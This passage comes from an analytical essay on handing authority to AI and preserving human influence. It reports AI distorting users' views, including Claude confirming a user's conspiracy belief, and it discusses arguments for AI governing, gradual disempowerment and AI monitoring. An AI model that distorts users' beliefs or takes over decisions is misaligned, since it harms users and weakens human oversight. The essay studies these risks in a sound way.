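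One critic worries most that if China's government received a share of space to use as it liked, a dictator might eventually rule as many as 10^52 people. The scenario forbids slavery and torture everywhere, but those bans would not prevent a dictatorship.

### Objections to the handover

The critic Richard Ngo wants a slower handover. The team can reply that the pause has no fixed end and that the AIs themselves may wait decades before building superintelligence. But the risks of hidden chips and broken treaties, which Alexander himself worries about, would press governments to finish within a decade or two. A gradual handover might satisfy both sides. Governments could first let AI veto the use of nuclear weapons for a fixed period, while people kept a veto of their own, and then decide whether to continue. This would take little time, but it couldn't show how the AI would behave once nobody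 could overrule it.

Obedient AI could also lock in people's values. A reader asked what would stop believers from telling their AI to keep them faithful to a religion or ideology forever. Another reader thought few people would be both so orthodox and so strategic, and expected even rigid beliefs to change within a couple of thousand years. The first reader replied that this required no strategy, because once one person had done it, others would copy them to prove their loyalty, and those who refused would look like doubters. This is a serious objection, because each person would have chosen freely and the AI would be perfectly aligned in the ordinary sense. A rule suggested in the discussion would ban permanent commitments by people who didn't understand what they were giving up, but someone would have to judge whether they understood, and in practice that would probably be an AI.

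The team also expects AI to help settle questions that philosophers haven't, such as exactly what counts as torture. A reader doubted that AI would be good enough at philosophy. One author replied that the AIs might be competent enough to solve nearly all of these problems, but agreed that this could be very difficult and might not happen by default, and wished the team had thought and written about it more carefully. Plan A's best answer is that many people would work with human-level AI for years before anyone had to rely on its moral judgment.

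The same author added that, by the stage the epilogue describes, people should in practice mostly be handing off to the AIs. Such a handoff goes well beyond a veto over nuclear weapons. If AI settled the largest moral and political questions, the policy layer would still exist but might have little left to decide.

Another proposal from that discussion, called coherent extrapolated volition, is for AI to act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. This would avoid locking in today's opinions. Critics reply that a version of themselves that had thought for a thousand years might be a stranger whose wishes they would reject. One participant suggested letting such future selves advise the present person, who would have the final say. This is closer to the role of Plan A's AI advisers than to the plan's handover of authority.

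### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of the AI companies began to argue about handover in public. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that if AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide would be irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once evidence shows they are safer.

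Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei said that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. In a 2024 essay, he imagined an economy in which AI systems distributed resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in humans. He has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

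Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted people to have agency over the future, and Castro reported that he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month. Neither named Anthropic, but the company replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

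Amodei responded to the Axios report on the day it appeared. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but often supports letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

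Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Williams uses "handoverism" for the belief that an all-powerful AI should have ultimate control over humanity's future. That goes far beyond letting AI make life-critical decisions, and most of the remarks Mills quotes fall well short of it. Williams also cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) reports an employee of a large AI company saying that rule by AI isn't his preferred outcome but that he can see no other option after superintelligence.

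That employee sounds more resigned than enthusiastic, which fits what Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the "silent consensus". In a Harvard lecture, Ball said that people in the industry share an intuition that handover is inevitable, without agreeing that it is good, and he urged his audience to reject that consensus (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). His essay adapted from the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), gives his own views and not necessarily OpenAI's.

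The executives disagree less than their language suggests. Altman, Wang and Amodei all oppose letting AI govern society, and all three run organisations that are automating more and more of society's work. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful for judging Plan A, since a final say over nuclear weapons is clearly a power of government. The distinction is less useful in case 4, where AI never governs but writes the contracts, approves the loans and drafts the laws, all tasks that people were glad to delegate. Amodei accepts that companies may need to slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs, which would help if governments decided which ones.

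His appeal to democratic processes also doesn't settle case 5, because the voters there use a democratic process to give away some of their authority. He says society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security, which might rule out the vote, but banning such votes would also limit self-determination.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any of the companies has a real alternative to handover. He thinks most of them know a handover is unpopular and hope to work out something democratic later, with AI's help. The only other plan he considers workable is not building superintelligence. If he is right, the executives who reject handover should say whether they would stop building superintelligence to avoid it. Kokotajlo's team has at least said which powers it would hand over and what it would want to know first.

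## How human influence could be written as a success condition

Plan A names the powers that governments would hand over to AI, but voters could lose their influence over everything else even if governments handed over nothing more. A plan can count case 4 as a failure only if it also states what people should still be able to do, precisely enough for someone to check. "People keep their influence" is too broad to check, so the table lists four narrower conditions and shows how each applies to the three cases in which AI does what it is told.

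| Condition | Case 3: a small group rules | Case 4: nobody seizes power | Case 5: voters hand over some decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can take back what they have delegated to AI | Fails, if "people" means the public | Fails, if taking it back has to be affordable | Fails, unless later voters can reverse the vote |
| Households direct a stated share of income or assets that doesn't depend on a government's goodwill | May pass until the rulers confiscate something | Fails | Passes |
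| Votes still change what governments do | Fails | Fails | Passes, if voters may exempt a few decisions |
| People form their views without hidden steering by those who control AI | Fails, if the rulers use AI to shape opinion | Passes | Passes, if the debate before the vote was free of it |

Published proposals relate to all four, but most are policies that don't specify what result would be good enough. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, call for research and governance to address the slow erosion of human influence, but don't say how much would be too much.

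### Taking decisions back

A legal right to take a decision back from an AI can be worth very little if people can no longer do the work themselves. A town council might be free to dismiss the AI that runs its water supply, but if the last human engineers retired ten years ago, the water could stop the next day. The condition therefore needs to limit how long the return to human control takes and how much disruption it causes. A plan could require that a government be able to return any public service to human staff within a year without the service collapsing. Officials could test this with a drill in which one district's tax office works without AI for a month.

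People wouldn't need to keep every old skill. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) count a lost skill as a loss of power only if people need it to understand their situation, judge what they value or act on it. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS hasn't lost power in this sense. By that standard, most accountants could forget how to do a tax return by hand, but a country would still need some people who could tell whether the AI's accounts were false.

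Of the policies in *Gradual Disempowerment*, human oversight of important decisions comes closest to preserving people's ability to take decision-making back from AI. Oversight is a weaker condition, since an official who approves a thousand AI decisions a day may be unable to make any of them without AI.

The condition may be too strict for case 5. An AI that guards nuclear weapons can't restrain a president planning a coup if the president can dismiss it. A plan could allow a short list of exceptions, each approved by voters and reversible through a slower process.

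### A share of income or assets

Tom Davidson of Forethought would give people influence through one-off grants of capital, and Hendrycks and colleagues would do so through compute keys. To turn these ideas into a success condition, a plan would have to specify what share of capital or compute must be held, and by whom.

Suppose a plan requires a country's households to direct at least 40% of all spending. If total spending is 1,000 and the richest 1% of households direct 390, the country meets the target even if all other households together direct only 10, or 1% of the total. Adding a minimum share for the poorer half of households would prevent this.

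No income is completely independent of government, since property depends on the courts. A more realistic condition is that no government could cut it quickly or quietly. The law might require two votes in parliament, with an election between them, before any cut. A ruler with an automated army could ignore that law, but until then, anyone checking the accounts in case 3 might find every household's property intact.

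The economic condition could also penalise a generous welfare state. If a country pays for housing, medicine and schools through taxes, households direct a smaller share of spending than they would if they bought these things themselves. They may still have just as much influence if voters really control the public budget. The economic condition therefore needs to be combined with a check on what votes achieve.

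### Votes that change policy

Elections take place on time in case 4, so a plan can't measure human influence just by counting them. A better check would compare what rival parties promised with what happened after each of them won. If taxes, policing and the pace of automation would have been the same whichever party won, the votes probably had little influence.

Similar results could also mean that everyone agrees. If 95% of voters want clean water, every party will provide it, and voters are still in charge as long as a government that stopped providing it would lose office. The condition depends on what would happen if voters changed their minds, which nobody can observe directly. The most useful evidence would come from occasions when voters wanted something that the government and the AI companies opposed. A plan could create such occasions by requiring binding votes on questions chosen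 by a citizens' assembly, with an independent body recording how many of the results the government carried out.

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, suggests how to keep elected bodies strong enough for this. He worries that legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive and may be unable to keep up. He wants oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong AI too. A large volume of documents can't hide wrongdoing from an AI monitor. It is also easier to let the monitor see secrets, because an agency could erase its memory afterwards.

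Barak doesn't want to depend on AI with a heroic character. He would not want a model to leak classified files on its own judgment, and he thinks a model inside a closed military network would know too little about the outside world to recognise a power grab. These are good reasons to prefer human institutions with AI tools, but the protection then lasts only as long as those institutions can act on what they learn. For example, a parliamentary committee might get an excellent report on the misuse of robot police but have nobody it could send to stop them.

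Case 5 shows that a success condition can't require that voters be able to change everything. Most democracies already partly insulate judges, and often central banks, from voters. It seems reasonable to let voters remove a few more decisions from ordinary politics, provided that they also control which decisions are removed.

### Views that people form for themselves

The danger is that whoever controls an AI that millions of people consult could secretly steer what they think. Kokotajlo's example of Claude favouring a job at Anthropic would be a small case of this. A success condition could not sensibly ban all influence, because teachers, newspapers and friends also influence what people think.

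Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, proposes that the law require AI companies to let other organisations adapt their models. Companies would give these organisations deep access for training but would not publish the weights. A trade union, for instance, could train and test its own AI adviser for its members. Kulveit worries that AI advisers will serve the institutions that built them. In the union's case, that worry would apply mainly to the underlying model, which the union might be unable to inspect fully.

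Like OpenAI's category of harmful manipulation, the condition is too loose for case 4, where the advisers are honest. Sharma and colleagues take the stricter view that an AI that replaces its user's value judgments with its own risks disempowering the user, even if it means well. But a plan that adopted this view would have to specify when taking advice becomes giving up one's judgment. The condition is most useful in case 5, because a vote to give AI authority means little if the AI or its owners secretly shaped the debate.

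### What researchers can measure now

The indicator with the longest history is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. It is about 60% in the United States and has drifted down since around 2000, long before chatbots. If it fell to 20%, most people would have lost much of their bargaining power as workers. But workers can also lose bargaining power while the labour share stays the same. Suppose 100 workers earn $60,000 each, and AI then replaces 50 of them while the pay of the others doubles. The wage bill is still $6 million, so if total income is unchanged, the labour share is too, even though half the workers have lost their bargaining power.

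Employment figures would show that. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide loss of jobs. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 11% since November 2022, while employment in less exposed occupations had grown about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

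*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the same researchers' results, warns that they haven't shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before people widely used generative AI, and national surveys show smaller gaps. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

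Evidence from Canada is mixed. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. MoneySense covered the agency's study of youth hiring under the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. But Bank of Canada researchers found that unemployed people have had more trouble getting jobs in exposed occupations. According to The Logic, the estimated gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers was 13.9 percentage points in 2025, up from 2.2 points in 2015–2019. Workers in both groups lost or left their jobs at about the same rate.

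These results can all be true. If companies keep their staff but hire fewer newcomers, total employment can keep growing for years while young people find it harder to start a career. The American researchers also think the gap comes mainly from less hiring. A fall in hiring may be the earliest warning of lost influence among the indicators available now, because people who never get a job can't go on strike.

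French institutions are also cautious. DG Trésor, the French treasury, sees an apparent slowdown in young people's employment but considers it too early to determine AI's total effect. It notes that companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. The Banque de France asked some 7,000 firms about generative AI in early 2026, and Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees were using it. The firms expected a moderately negative effect on jobs over the next three years, though they may be wrong about their own plans.

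Even perfect employment data would leave out much of case 4. Someone can have a well-paid job carrying out an AI's instructions, and someone else can retire at 40 with enough property to influence a whole industry. Job figures also don't show whether anyone in government listens.

Anthropic's study of conversations comes closer to the condition about people's views. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this study and *Gradual Disempowerment*. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks: that Claude might distort a user's picture of reality, make moral judgments for the user, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values.

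The most common severe risk was that a conversation could distort a user's view of reality. This risk appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample, including some in which Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with this severe risk. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three risks was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, than in those about software, at under 1%.

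The study mostly measures potential because a transcript rarely shows what a user did next. The researchers found signs of actual distortion of users' beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of their actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret taking advice don't come back to tell the chatbot.

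The ratings also warrant some caution. Claude Opus 4.5 produced them, so one Claude model was judging conversations with others. Its ratings were within one level of the human ratings over 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated everything "mild" would miss by more than one level only when people chose "severe".

A bigger limitation is that the study looks at one conversation at a time. If a chatbot slightly favoured one candidate across ten million conversations, each conversation could look harmless even if together they decided an election. Researchers would need to ask the same political questions in many forms, compare the answers of different companies' models, and follow what voters later believed. Even if the AI had no bias, they would still have to find out whether people had stopped thinking about politics for themselves.

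### Control and wide distribution

A plan that adopts these conditions will sometimes have to weaken other conditions. Barak describes the main conflict as control versus distribution. Limiting the best AI to a few trusted people makes misuse easier to prevent but gives those people more power. Spreading it widely helps citizens, journalists and rival companies defend themselves, but gives terrorists the same abilities.

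Deciding how many people should have access to a powerful model is hard, as an invented example shows. Suppose a billion people have access to a model that could help make a pathogen, and 100 of them want to use it for that. If monitoring has an independent 99% chance of catching each of the 100, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it has a 99.9% chance of catching each, that falls to about 10%. If only 10,000 vetted people had access, probably none of them would want to make a pathogen, but they would have an enormous advantage over everyone else.

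An attacker who gets past the monitor can still fail. Barak wants governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect new viruses early and prepare vaccines quickly. He regards a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions as a way to gain time to build these defences. He also expects monitoring to deter people. A North Korean intelligence officer might risk a refusal from an American model, but not the discovery of the whole plot. That seems right for spies, who have careers and secrets to protect, but less so for cult members who expect to die in the attack.

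Barak replies to those who would reserve powerful models for governments and AI companies that these are the riskiest users. If a model is reliable enough for national security or for training its successor, he argues, the company should also be able to make it safe enough for the public. He acknowledges that a model in a closed environment faces different attacks from one with a billion users. The argument is somewhat hasty, because a general can be trustworthy with a model that a stranger could use to kill thousands. Still, Barak fairly puts the burden on anyone who wants restrictions to explain why the users who keep access are safer. He accepts restrictions that are narrow and address specific, measurable risks.

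Greenblatt's proposal is meant to provide some of the benefits of distribution without publishing the weights. It still weakens security, since every outside organisation with deep access to a model is another place where a theft could start. Monitoring is also risky, because a system that reads everyone's questions to find terrorists could also find dissidents. Barak would let only AI monitors see the data, with strict rules about what they may report and how long they may keep it, but in case 3 the rulers would write those rules.

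A halt on superintelligence involves a similar choice, because inspectors need intrusive powers to enforce it. Barak worries that this could concentrate power, but was pleasantly surprised that Plan A combines its controls with open research and wide access to AI. Enforcing a halt and keeping power dispersed don't have to conflict at every point, since open research, for example, can expose hidden loyalties without giving everyone the models.

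### Whether to add the condition at all

One objection is that human influence is too vague to be a success condition. Governments could keep arguing about whether households should direct 30% or 40% of spending, and could meet either target without giving people more power. A plan with a clear rule against stealing model weights might be more useful than one with an unclear rule about democracy. Greenblatt also doubts that a gradual loss of influence would kill huge numbers of people, which is a reason to put survival first.

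The clearer conditions also contain some arbitrary numbers. Anthropic's threshold for automated research allows models to cost up to five times as much as the staff they replace. That multiple is arbitrary, but it helps the company decide what to do. A plan could likewise set a provisional figure for household assets and revise it as researchers learn more. The condition about votes is harder to express as a number, but a plan that used only the measurable conditions could reward a government that made its citizens rich while ignoring them. It would be better to state the votes condition in words and ask independent people to judge whether it is met, as courts do with "reasonable care".

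A more serious objection is that the condition could stop people from delegating decisions to AI even when AI would make better ones. If an AI diagnoses cancer more accurately than doctors do, requiring a doctor to make the diagnosis will cause avoidable deaths. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, points out that much research since the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 work has found that statistical prediction can beat human judgment in some fields. Collins has argued for handing more decisions to AI, but also recognizes that this could end badly.

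None of the four conditions requires that rule. A hospital can use the AI for every diagnosis, as long as people can change how it works or replace it. Sharma and colleagues similarly don't treat deference as disempowerment in itself, since a patient may sensibly defer to a doctor. But to keep the ability to take decisions back, the hospital would have to train and pay doctors whose diagnoses it rarely needed, which would seem stranger as the AI improved. A plan would have to choose where this ability is worth the expense, and courts, armies and elections seem better candidates than most laboratories.

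People may also not want the influence that the condition protects. Claude's users gave more approval than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this might reflect a weakness in training AI on people's short-term preferences, or a lasting human wish to defer. Some users who regretted their messages had presumably liked them when Claude wrote them, so approval at the time is poor evidence of what people want from their lives.

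Barak would reject a future in which AI or a small unelected group controls humanity, even if people were materially well off. Others might accept that future in exchange for a cure for cancer and a four-day weekend. A success condition that protects people's option to decide doesn't force them to use it, and those who are tired of politics could leave decisions to their advisers. They would still have to fund the human staff and the audits, and perhaps accept slower growth. If an informed public voted against this several times, years apart, it would be hard to tell them that the plan had failed. A plan could still require that each vote leave the public able to choose differently at the next one.
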